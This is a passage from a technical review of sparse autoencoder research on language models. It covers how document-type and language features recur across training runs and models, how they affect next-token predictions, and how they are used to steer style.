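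Stricter tests are less reassuring than the average correlation of 0.81. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

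By this rule, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the missing features respond to legal text. One responds to definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, such as disclaimers, licence terms and court documents. Its label predicted its activity well (a score of 0.91). Its partner in the second dictionary responds instead to punctuation and short connecting words. Another missing feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner responds to characters inside longer words.

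These are the kinds of features that someone searching for document types would hope to find. But Paulo and Belrose picked the examples because they had good labels and poor matches in the second dictionary, so the examples can't show how often legal features fail to recur. The second dictionary could also cover the same tokens with several narrower legal features, which a one-to-one pairing would miss.

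The design of the SAE strongly affects how often features reappear across training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and recorded how often each feature reappeared. They counted a match when two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and ignored the encoder, a more lenient rule than Paulo and Belrose's. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The next table compares designs with roughly 60 active features per token.

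| SAE design | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most reproducible but rebuild the activations less accurately. Wang and colleagues also used ReLU with a penalty, which helps explain their high figure. More training reduced TopK's unstable share early on, but the share then levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

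Most features that fail to recur are minor. In the TopK dictionaries, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. "Substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

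This gives some reason to expect features for document types to be stable. A context feature is active on many different words and, if its kind of text is common, on many tokens, so it should resemble the stable features more than the unstable ones. There is less reason to expect stability from a feature for a rare genre, which is active on fewer tokens. Nobody seems to have measured how often features for a labelled source or register reappear, though The Pile would make this fairly easy.

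An unstable feature can still reflect something in the model. Suppose a model represents definitions, obligations and citations with three directions that lie in one plane. Two dictionaries might both find that plane but describe it with different sets of directions, so their features wouldn't match. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data like this, with 20 features in a plane and 80 pointing in unrelated directions. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space.

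### Making dictionaries more stable

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. For TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The 35% is a share of live features, meaning those still in use. In Jedryszek and Crook's sparsest setting, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features live. If 35% of those recurred, that is about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of reproducible features roughly doubled, which is a real gain but much smaller than the increase in the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have had much the same effect. A penalty that removes nine-tenths of a dictionary could also easily remove the features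 for rare genres.

Pooling several runs avoids this loss. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and was slightly better at classifying text with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656). The method requires several training runs, but it seems better for producing a reproducible list of document-type features.

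### Moving features from one model to another

Two models might have similar relationships among their features even where individual features match poorly. Lan, Torr and colleagues paired features by activation correlation, then measured how well linear transformations could align the two sets of directions (*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). For calendar features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the score was 0.65, compared with 0.07 when they shuffled the pairs.

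Their filters make the result hard to apply to document types. They dropped features whose strongest activations were on punctuation, spaces or line breaks, because pairs containing them greatly lowered the scores. That would exclude many layout features. They also required both features in a pair to share a word among their five strongest tokens. A context feature for legal text could fail this test because it peaked on "lessee" in one model and "hereby" in the other. In most comparisons, only 10 to 30% of the pairs remained after filtering.

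Model stitching skips the matching step. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a map from the residual stream of a small model to that of a larger one from the same family, and a second map back. Each has the form

$$\mathcal{T}(\mathbf{h})=\mathbf{h}P+\mathbf{b},$$

with a learned matrix *P* and offset **b**. Once the map exists, multiplying a feature's direction by *P* gives the corresponding direction in the other model, so a whole dictionary can move at once.

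To test the map, the team ran text through the lower layers of GPT-2 Small, translated the activations, and used the upper layers of GPT-2 Medium to finish the prediction. The loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 Small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 Medium, so the translation preserved nearly all of the small model's performance. Dictionaries transferred to the larger model didn't work as well as dictionaries trained on it, but using them as a starting point saved 30 to 50% of the computation needed to train a new one.

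One of Chen and colleagues' experiments comes close to separating features of form from features of content. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called features that were active on every version structural and the rest semantic. Structural features transferred between the GPT-2 models fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

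A feature for casual or legal register should still activate after such a rewrite if the new sentence keeps the same register, so it would count as structural, but so would a feature for the last comma in a list. The result gives some reason to expect register features to transfer well, although none were tested.

The same map can transfer a direction for writing in a particular language between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and it worked better for more common languages. Directions for following general formatting instructions transferred less successfully, so results for one structural property may not hold for others.

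### One space or one dictionary for several models

Building a separate map for every pair of models soon becomes impractical. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has one translation into the space and one out of it. They trained the space on four models from different developers, with different tokenizers, by comparing activations at points where a token ended in all four. Part of the training loss favors placing the different models' activations for the same text close together. They then froze the space and connected a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its two translations.

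A probe trained in this space on the four original models also worked on OLMo. Its AUC averaged 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original four over nine properties, including whether a text was about mathematics or science. Probes trained separately on each original model's activations averaged 0.963. A researcher could presumably train one probe to detect contracts and use it on all five models.

Not every model can join the interface, however. Kim and colleagues first tested whether a simple linear map could align each candidate with a Llama model. They used the map to match a text's activation in one model to the same text among 4,096 in the other. The match was correct at least 90% of the time for every model they kept, and at most 5% of the time for every model they rejected. The interface shows that compatible models can share a probe, but the rejected models are evidence against all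 models arranging their activations in the same way, up to a linear map.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature number 500, say, is meant to represent the same thing in all of them. During half of the training, the models choose the active features jointly:

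$$I=\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_{m}\frac{\mathbf{a}_m}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_m\rVert}\Big),$$

where **a**ₘ lists the strengths that model *m*'s encoder computes. The rest of the time, one randomly chosen model decides alone, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model.

Dividing each model's list of strengths by its Euclidean length keeps a model with large activations from dominating the totals. Suppose that only one feature may be active, and that one model gives strengths of 3 for contracts and 4 for chat logs while another gives 1.2 and 0.5. The raw totals are 4.2 for contracts and 4.5 for chat logs, so the chat log feature is selected. After the division, the totals are about 1.52 and 1.18, and the contract feature is selected instead, because the second model's two strengths differ more relative to their size.

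When features were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separate dictionaries matched afterwards. The stronger correlation is partly by design, since the training loss also requires each model's features to reconstruct the other models' activations. The small drop in explained variance is better evidence that the models have a lot in common, because a shared dictionary should have explained much less if they represented text in very different ways.

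### Base models and their chat versions

A chat model starts as a copy of its base model, so a researcher can try the same dictionary on both. Kissane and colleagues did this in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (2024), which Chen and colleagues cite. The result in the title is consistent with Minder and colleagues' finding that many features that look new in a chat model are artifacts.

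Results from separately trained dictionaries are harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues compared layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model, with the same layer of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Only 7% of the feature pairs passed their filters, and these had an average activation correlation of 0.66. But the models come from different releases, one dictionary is twice as large as the other, the SAE designs differ, and the test used only 10,000 tokens. Any of these could account for the small number of matches, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of chat training.

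The shared methods can also be used with chat models. Kim and colleagues connected ten more models to their interface, including some trained to follow instructions, and Ognev and colleagues attached such models to their dictionary without changing its features or labels. These tests covered features in general. It would be useful to know whether a base model's features for forum threads or chat logs still respond to the same text after chat training, since that training consists largely of conversations.

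### The text used to train the dictionary

An SAE's dictionary depends on both the model's training data and the text that researchers run through the model to collect activations. Suppose a feature for contracts would lower the SAE's loss by 0.2 on every contract token. If contracts make up 1% of the text used to collect activations, the feature lowers the average loss by 0.002. If that text contains no contracts, the feature doesn't lower the loss at all, and the SAE will learn a different feature instead, however well the model represents contracts.

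The opposite can happen when the corpus contains a lot of one kind of text. Bricken and colleagues found a set of features for internet chat transcripts in their small model, which could generate a line with a nickname in angle brackets followed by a remark about Ubuntu. They attributed this to the Linux chat logs in The Pile. If the dictionary for the same model were trained only on novels, it might have none of these features.

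The variety of text in the corpus matters as well as the amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the activations, no method that only rebuilds those activations can reliably separate them. If all the legal text in a corpus consists of American court opinions, training does not push the dictionary to separate legal register from American court vocabulary. The resulting feature could recur perfectly across seeds and still fail on other legal text, such as a British lease.

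In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries of one design on Gemma 2 2B, matching those trained on fewer activations against one trained on 500 million. The share of features with a strict match in the full dictionary rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction and the accuracy of single-feature probes were already close to those of the full dictionary. Two dictionaries trained on little text could therefore both identify court opinions well while using features that don't match.

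When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations that were far apart instead of sampling them at random, automatic labels scored better in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. This method might help with rare genres, although the team didn't test that. It also favours unusually large activations, which could be rare for reasons unrelated to genre.

Training on the relevant kind of text is a more direct remedy, and it improved Dugan and colleagues' detectors of machine-written text. Someone looking for features of contracts should probably include contracts in the dictionary's training text, then test the features on other legal writing to see whether they are too narrow.

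### Does recurrence show that a feature is real?

Many researchers take recurrence as a sign that a feature belongs to the model and isn't a by-product of the SAE. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Similar features appear in dictionaries that researchers train separately, from different seeds or on different models.
2. An accident of one training run would be unlikely to appear again in another.
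3. If a feature isn't an accident, it must come from something the models represent.

The evidence supports the first premise for many features, but only for a minority under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The second premise is hard to dispute. The third is the weakest, because separate runs also use the same method and text.

A method for finding features can make the same mistake in every run. For example, feature absorption might leave a legal feature inactive on "Lessee" in every run, even if the model itself has no such gap. Bricken and colleagues allow for this when they write that features might come from dictionary learning "in some consistent way".

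Features may also recur across models because the models process the same kinds of text. Court opinions, for example, have a distinctive vocabulary, and activations carry information about the words that produced them. Even an untrained network's activations might therefore cluster by document type, and any SAE could find the clusters. The recurrence would then reflect the text rather than anything the models had learned.

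Researchers can test whether features depend on what a model has learned by randomizing the model's weights and keeping the text the same. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same procedure as for the trained model. A much smaller share of the features were stable, and most were unstable. Automatic labels would not have revealed this instability, because features of the random model could still get high scores. The shuffled-weights control by Bricken and colleagues, described earlier, is further evidence that features depend on learning.

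This is a good reply to the claim that text alone makes features recur, but it doesn't address models that have learned the same quirks from the same corpus. Both of Bricken and colleagues' models have the *PLOS ONE* feature because The Pile is full of such citations. The feature is real in both models, but a model trained on other text might not learn it. Wang and colleagues' Pythia and Mamba models also shared a corpus. The models in SharedSAE are a better test because they come from four developers, although their training data presumably overlaps too, and the method pushes them towards agreement.

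The argument doesn't work in reverse. A feature may fail to recur because each dictionary divides its region differently, or because it has split into narrower features.

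## How document-type features change the next token

A feature for legal text can affect the next token in two ways. It can directly raise the scores of tokens that are common in legal text, such as "lessee" and "hereby". It can also change what later layers do, for example by letting a later neuron complete a legal phrase. The features that Bricken and colleagues studied can only act directly, because they are in the only feed-forward layer of a one-layer model. In deeper models, a feature can act in both ways.

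### Raising the scores of typical tokens

Bricken and colleagues calculated a feature's logit weights by following the path from the neurons to the output. For a feature with direction **d** and a token *v*, the weight is

$$w_v = \mathbf{d}\,W_{\text{out}}\,N\,\mathbf{u}_v,$$

where *W*_out is the matrix through which the feed-forward layer writes to the residual stream, *N* approximates the rescaling that the model applies before the output, and **u**ᵥ is the token's output vector. Adding the same amount to every token's score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the weights matter. The team therefore shifted each feature's weights to give them a median of zero.

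A context feature can raise many tokens at once. If a set of tokens has total probability *p* and the feature raises all their scores by δ, the new total is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{p\,e^{\delta} + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose that legal terms have a total probability of 0.02 and the feature raises all their scores by 2. Since *e*² is about 7.39, the new total is 0.148/(0.148 + 0.98), or about 0.13. If the next token is a legal term, the loss falls by 1.88. If the total had started at 0.90, it would have risen to 0.985, and the loss would have fallen by only 0.09. The feature is therefore most useful where the rest of the model has not yet detected the kind of text.

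Probabilities must add up to 1, so making legal terms more likely makes every other token less likely. In the first case, each of the other tokens becomes about 11% less likely, which adds 0.12 to the loss whenever one of them comes next. The feature still lowers the average loss if legal terms follow more than about 6% of the time, so even a rather unreliable signal can be useful.

Most of the Arabic-script feature's logit weights cluster around zero. A much smaller cluster, made up of Arabic characters and pieces of characters, has much higher weights. Two of the tokens in this cluster are common first halves of characters that the tokenizer splits. The Hebrew feature has a similar second cluster. Once the first half of a Hebrew character appears, another feature becomes active and makes the tokens that could complete it more likely.

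The base64 feature's weights have no such clean gap, because many base64 tokens also occur in other text. The token "fr" is plausible in base64 but is also an abbreviation for French. Legal text is probably more like base64 than like Arabic. "Party" is common in contracts but also appears in birthday invitations, so a legal feature should raise its score only slightly.

Logit weights could overstate a feature's effect in three ways:

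- The weights could be too small to matter once multiplied by the feature's strength.
- Other features could already have made the favoured tokens so unlikely that the increase hardly changes anything.
- The approximation *N* could be poor.

The earlier ablation of the Arabic feature suggests that none of these problems matters much here. Ablation hurt predictions of Arabic script more where the feature had been stronger, and the only tokens it made easier to predict were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. This fits the arithmetic above, because a full stop is not among the tokens the feature raises, so it loses probability when the feature is active. The earlier steering test, in which the model switched from counting to Arabic script, also confirms the effect.

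A feature can also be active slightly before its kind of text begins. The DNA feature is active on the characters "5'-", which conventionally come before a DNA sequence, and removing the feature made the letters that follow harder to predict. "DNA is about to appear" may therefore describe this feature better than "this is DNA".

Token-in-context features make the direct route more precise. A context feature for mathematics that raises "theorem" would raise it after every word, including words that a noun can't follow. A feature for "the" in mathematics raises nouns like "theorem" only after "the", where a noun is likely. Narrower versions raise the nouns of a single field, such as "dataset" in machine learning. The general version also raises adjectives such as "latter", which often come between "the" and its noun.

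These examples are among the clearest in the dictionary, so it is useful to test typical features too. Bricken and colleagues gave a language model, Claude, descriptions of when features are active and asked whether each feature would raise the score of a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The text that activates a typical feature is therefore related to the tokens whose scores it raises, though often loosely.

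### Direct effects in larger models

Researchers can make the same calculation for deeper models, where it covers only the direct route. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) did this for informal language in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their examples use the same word literally and as slang, as in "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire". They looked for features that were active more often on the slang uses, and found ten in layer 20 that ranked among the top 100 in English, Hebrew and Russian.

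About half of the ten features favour informal English tokens, such as "dudes", "vibes" and "swag". The others favour tokens with no obvious pattern. The target word is the same in its slang and literal uses, so the features can't simply be detecting particular slang words, although the two uses still differ in meaning and often in topic. Features that separated the two uses only in Hebrew or Russian also often favoured English tokens, so a feature's favoured tokens can be a poor guide to the text that activates it.

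Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied the same calculation to whole dictionaries. They counted a feature as semantic if its ten most favoured tokens were similar both in spelling and in meaning, as the model represents it, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. One such feature favours "freezer", "frozen", "chilled" and similar words. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B met both criteria. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from nearly zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last.

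They then removed 100 of these features per layer in the two larger models. The score of the token a feature most promotes typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 when they removed other features of matching size that were active at the same position. The calculation from the weights therefore predicts real effects, at least on the text where a feature is most active.

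The share of one quarter is weak evidence about document-type features. Liu and Deng chose their cutoffs by hand, and their criteria would probably exclude a good feature for legal text. Such a feature might slightly raise the probability of "lessee", "hereby", "pursuant" and hundreds of other words that differ in spelling and meaning. A context feature could fail the criteria because its effect is spread across many words, even if the total effect is large.

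Liu and Deng also measured an indirect effect, on attention in the next layer. A feature can change which earlier tokens a position attends to, or how much later positions attend to that position. When the researchers removed features they had identified from the weights as having the first role, the attention pattern typically changed 43 to 2,161 times as much as when they removed comparable features. For the second role, it changed 9 to 37 times as much. A legal feature could help the model find the definition of "Premises" many pages earlier in this way, but Liu and Deng did not sort their features by kind of text.

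### A German neuron and the neurons that depend on it

The best-documented indirect effect of a context feature involves a neuron in layer 3 of Pythia 70M that is active on German text. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues studied it in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), using German and English European Parliament proceedings from The Pile.

They removed the neuron's information by mean ablation, which holds the neuron at its average value on English text instead of setting it to zero. Suppose the neuron averages 0.3 on English and 2.0 on German. Later layers may have come to rely on a value of at least 0.3. Setting the neuron to zero would remove that constant as well as the signal for German, whereas holding it at 0.3 removes only the signal. In the fully trained model, mean ablation raised the loss on German text by over 10%, a large effect for one neuron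 out of about 12,000.

To separate the two routes, the team combined the results of different runs:

1. For the direct effect, they ran the intact model and saved the outputs of every layer after the neuron. They then ablated the neuron but kept the later layers' saved outputs, so only the neuron's own contribution to the final scores changed.
2. For the indirect effect, they ran the model with the neuron ablated and saved the later layers' outputs. They then left the neuron intact but substituted those outputs, so only the later layers' response changed.

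To illustrate how to read the results, suppose the correct token competes with one other token, whose score is 0. The German neuron directly adds 1 to the correct token's score and also causes a later neuron to add 3.

| What the ablation removes | Score of the correct token | Loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.02 | |
| Direct effect | 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Indirect effect | 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
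| Both | 0 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The two separate increases add up to only about half of the total. A token that is already very likely can lose some of its score without losing much probability, so the first removal has less effect than the second.

Quirke and colleagues found that the German neuron affected predictions on German text both directly and indirectly. It directly raised the scores of 188 common German tokens and had almost no effect on 188 common English ones. It also controlled neurons in later layers that detect the beginning of a common German word sequence and raise the score of the token that completes it. These later neurons do this only when the German neuron is active.

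A neuron can use a threshold to respond only when two conditions are met together. Suppose the right word sequence adds 1 to a later neuron's input, a neuron that is active on German text adds another 1, and the later neuron becomes active only above 1.5. The later neuron then needs both inputs. This could let the model predict a German noun after "die" in a German speech but not in an English sentence about death.

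The team collected 189 sequences of three tokens that depend on the German neuron. They tested each sequence after 20 tokens drawn at random from the most common German tokens. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences, mostly through the indirect route, so the effect doesn't require a meaningful sentence. But the team selected sequences with a larger indirect than direct effect, so this sample can't show which route matters more in general, or what share of German word sequences work this way.

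### Reliance came later than detection

Quirke and colleagues also followed the neuron through training, using checkpoints, the copies of the model that its developers saved along the way. The neuron separated German from English with an F1 of 0.90 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by over 10% at checkpoint 100. Between those two checkpoints, the model's reliance on the neuron grew at least 25-fold, although the neuron's accuracy had little room to improve.

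The model had also learned to predict the 189 sequences by about checkpoint 10, before it relied on the German neuron. Its loss on them barely improved as it came to rely on the neuron more. An ablation measures how much the finished model depends on a neuron, which may be much more than the neuron improved the model's predictions. So if the model had never learned this neuron, its loss on German might not have been 10% higher.

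It is unclear why the model came to depend on the neuron, but Quirke and colleagues suspect that this dependence reduces interference. Neurons that recognise word sequences probably share space with many other features, so unrelated text could partly activate them. Requiring a signal for German would prevent some of these false activations.

The German neuron is also unusual among the neurons that detect German. At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85, but ablating most of them individually had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Many had stopped separating the languages by checkpoint 15. A probe at checkpoint 10 could therefore have found a neuron that detected German accurately but that the model hardly used.

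When the team removed a detector, the many others could have compensated for it. This explains the main neuron's small effect at checkpoint 20 less well, because most of the detectors that could have replaced it had already disappeared. More likely, later layers had not yet learned to use the neuron.

A newer experiment on a larger model supports the same distinction. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared two ways of choosing language-specific neurons in Llama 2 7B. An older method, LAPE, chooses neurons that are active mainly on one language. CRANE divides the model's output score among the neurons that contributed to it and chooses those whose contributions stand out in one language. Le and Li set each group of neurons to zero and tested the model on exam questions in the corresponding language.

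| Language | No neurons removed | Chosen by activity | Chosen by contribution | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8% | 45.8% | 34.8% | 42.5% |
| Vietnamese | 37.2% | 38.3% | 22.3% | 36.0% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 34.1% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

Removing the neurons chosen by activity did less damage than removing random ones. Removing CRANE's choices did far more damage in English and Vietnamese, but in Chinese it did less damage than removing random neurons. CRANE's groups were also only partly specific to a language, since removing the Vietnamese group lowered the English score to 35.2%, almost as far as removing the English group did. The experiment is good evidence that activity is a poor guide to importance, but weaker evidence that CRANE finds neurons specific to one language.

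### Why one neuron matters less in a larger model

Gurnee and colleagues set single context neurons to zero in Pythia models of different sizes. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller, so the effect of one neuron shrank roughly in proportion to its share of the model's neurons. With only two sizes to compare, this may be a coincidence.

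One explanation is that a larger model has room for several neurons that carry the signal for French, so the others can replace the missing one. It may also split French into narrower categories, each with its own neuron. The other explanation is that a larger model might recognise so many individual French words and phrases that a general signal for French adds little.

Removing one neuron can't distinguish these explanations, but removing every neuron that carries the signal can, because losing the signal would do little damage only if it were unimportant. The useful experiments therefore remove groups of neurons or a direction that several neurons may write to.

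Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, tested three chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and program code), they set to zero the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on that kind. They measured how much the loss rose, then subtracted the rise caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. Averaged over the four kinds, the remaining rise on the matching text was 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 in the three models, from smallest to largest. The loss on the other kinds hardly changed.

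Removing neurons had the biggest effect on Chinese in the largest model, Mistral 7B, where the loss rose by 8.58. The correct token became more than 5,000 times less likely on average, so the model had essentially lost the ability to predict Chinese. Removing the same neurons raised the loss on English by only 0.013. Even removing 0.5% of the neurons (2,293) raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09.

Language-specific computation is clearly still important in these larger models, and it is spread over many neurons. But those neurons aren't necessarily backups for one another. A group of more than 9,000 probably includes many that handle particular Chinese words, as well as any that signal Chinese in general. Without the neurons for particular words, a model would do badly even if it still recognised the language.

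The increase with size is also less certain than it looks, because the three models differ in developer, tokenizer and training data as well as size.

Dictionary features provide a narrower test, because a feature's direction can combine many neurons. *LangFIR* (2026) removed only two language-specific features at a time from Llama 3.1 8B. The loss rose substantially on text in the target language and hardly at all on other languages, with larger effects in later layers. Such an effect from only two directions is some evidence that the general signal matters and that single neurons carry only part of it.

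English was an exception, since removing its features changed almost nothing in most layers. *LangFIR* suggests that English may be mixed with general concepts and spread over many features. Ordinary edited prose, the default kind of writing in much training data, might be similarly hard to remove.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested for redundancy by removing several French features from Gemma 2 2B, first separately and then together. Removing them together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the separate increases, which did not happen for other languages. Features that back each other up would produce this pattern, but so would features that simply add to the same scores. In the German example with two routes, the combined damage was twice the sum of the parts without any redundancy. Comparing scores instead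 of losses would help distinguish the two cases, because if the features simply add, the combined effect on the scores would equal the sum of the separate effects.

The same arithmetic may explain an asymmetry that Andrylie and colleagues found in the language features of Llama 3.2 1B. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting that language. Amplifying them had little effect on that language but could change predictions in other languages. If the model is already nearly certain that the next token will be French, raising the scores of French tokens further makes little difference.

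Together, these results suggest that the signal is spread over many neurons, with at least some redundancy, rather than unimportant. Other work on large models also gives reason to expect a small effect. Even the choice of verb form that Arora and colleagues studied in Llama 3.1 8B involved about 200 neurons. But all the group experiments on context concern languages or code, so a larger model might still rely less on a general signal for patents.

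### Law, encyclopedias and academic subjects

Most of the causal evidence is about language and script, which are easier to label than genre and have more distinctive tokens. The main exception is the patent neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied in 2023. When they set it to zero, the loss rose mainly on patent documents and stayed almost the same on other sources. The model therefore uses this neuron to predict patent text. The experiment doesn't show whether the neuron works directly, by making words like "embodiment" more likely, or through later neurons, as the German neuron does.

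Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tested seven open models on multiple-choice legal questions from China, the United States and Switzerland. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changed with that activation, then set the top-scoring 0.5% to zero. In Qwen3 14B, this reduced accuracy on the Chinese questions from 68.4% to 0.1%, while zeroing random neurons left it at 66.5%.

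A score of 0.1% is far below chance, so the damaged model had probably stopped producing usable answers. The scores seem to depend on the form of the answer in other ways too. In Qwen3 8B, removing random neurons raised accuracy on the Swiss questions from 14.2% to 43.6%, which is hard to explain as an improvement in legal reasoning.

The three legal tests shared relatively many of their important neurons and tended to fail together, even though they covered different legal systems and several languages. The comparison included multiple-choice questions on medicine and everyday physics, so a shared answer format probably doesn't fully explain the overlap. These neurons may well help with legal content, but testing whether they also help a model predict the next word of a contract would require measuring its loss on contracts.

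Armstrong and colleagues took their English sample from Wikipedia articles and their Spanish and Chinese samples from a collection of translations. Some of their "English" neurons might therefore be neurons for encyclopedic prose. Testing the same neurons on English chat logs or fiction would show which description is better.

Their code neurons are mainly active on code, but they also affect performance on other kinds of text. Removing them lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, even though the problems are in ordinary English. The test had only 150 questions, but the effect appeared in all three models.

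For academic subjects, the same team found much less separation. A probe could distinguish four groups of exam questions, including biomedicine and the humanities, with over 85% accuracy. But when the team compared each neuron's average activity across the four groups, none of about 939,000 neurons had even 60% of its activity in one group. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the same test for a language or code. Removing the neurons most associated with a subject harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others, compared with at least 37 times for languages and code.

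Armstrong and colleagues attribute neuron specialisation to training data that falls into parts with different tokens. Chinese and English share few tokens, whereas questions about biology and physics share most of theirs. On this account, document types should fall in between, because contracts and patents share their grammar and most of their common words with other English prose but have vocabulary and set phrases of their own. The patent neuron shows that a document type can have a neuron that matters for prediction, at least in a Pythia model and for text as uniform as the background section of a US patent.

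## Steering style and format with these features

Removing the patent neuron makes a model worse at predicting patents, but activating it may not make the model write one. An ablation experiment measures how well the model predicts existing text. In a steering experiment, the model writes the text itself, and each token becomes part of its input, so errors can accumulate. There is also no original to compare the result with, so somebody has to judge whether the text has the intended style, is readable, and still does what the prompt asked.

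Steering can also produce activations unlike any the model had in training, for example when a strong contract signal is added to a soup recipe. If the output is gibberish, the feature might still be important in real contracts, and even a coherent change might be a response to the unusual activation rather than the feature's normal effect.

### How strong a push

The usual method adds the same vector at every token position *t*:

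$$\mathbf{h}'_t=\mathbf{h}_t+\alpha\,\mathbf{v},$$

where **h** is the activation, **v** is the feature's direction with length one, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes against the feature. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, show what happens as α grows, using a feature for dogs and a prompt that asks the model to complete the words "I wish". At half their standard strength, a sentence about the value of every person ended in "yappy bark". At double strength, the output was a string of words like "leash", "crate" and "puppy" with no grammar.

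How large a push is depends on the length of the activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an average length of about 840 in Qwen3 1.7B while the model writes. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles gives a length of √(840² + 1,000²), or about 1,306. The new activation is 1.55 times as long as the old one and points 50 degrees away from it, so the added vector now makes up most of it. The paper's measurements at this strength were close to these figures. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the activations had a length of about 35, a strength of 10 was enough to change the text.

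Dictionaries also differ in scale. The average strength of an active feature is about 1.8 in a GPT-2 dictionary and about 280 in one for Gemma 3 1B. Joshi and colleagues therefore take a strength that works in one model and multiply it by the ratio of these averages to get a strength for the other. A strength of 5 in GPT-2 becomes 5 × 280/1.8, or roughly 780, in Gemma. In a search over many values, 500 worked best for medical text, but the calibrated strength achieved 97% of that improvement. When Gemma was steered towards finance at the uncalibrated strength of 5, it wrote a story about driving to a funeral. Some reported steering failures may therefore have come from using too low a strength.

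### Features that detect text and features that drive it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text so far, from output features, which mainly change what the model writes next. They score every feature for both roles, and both scores are based on the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights for that feature.

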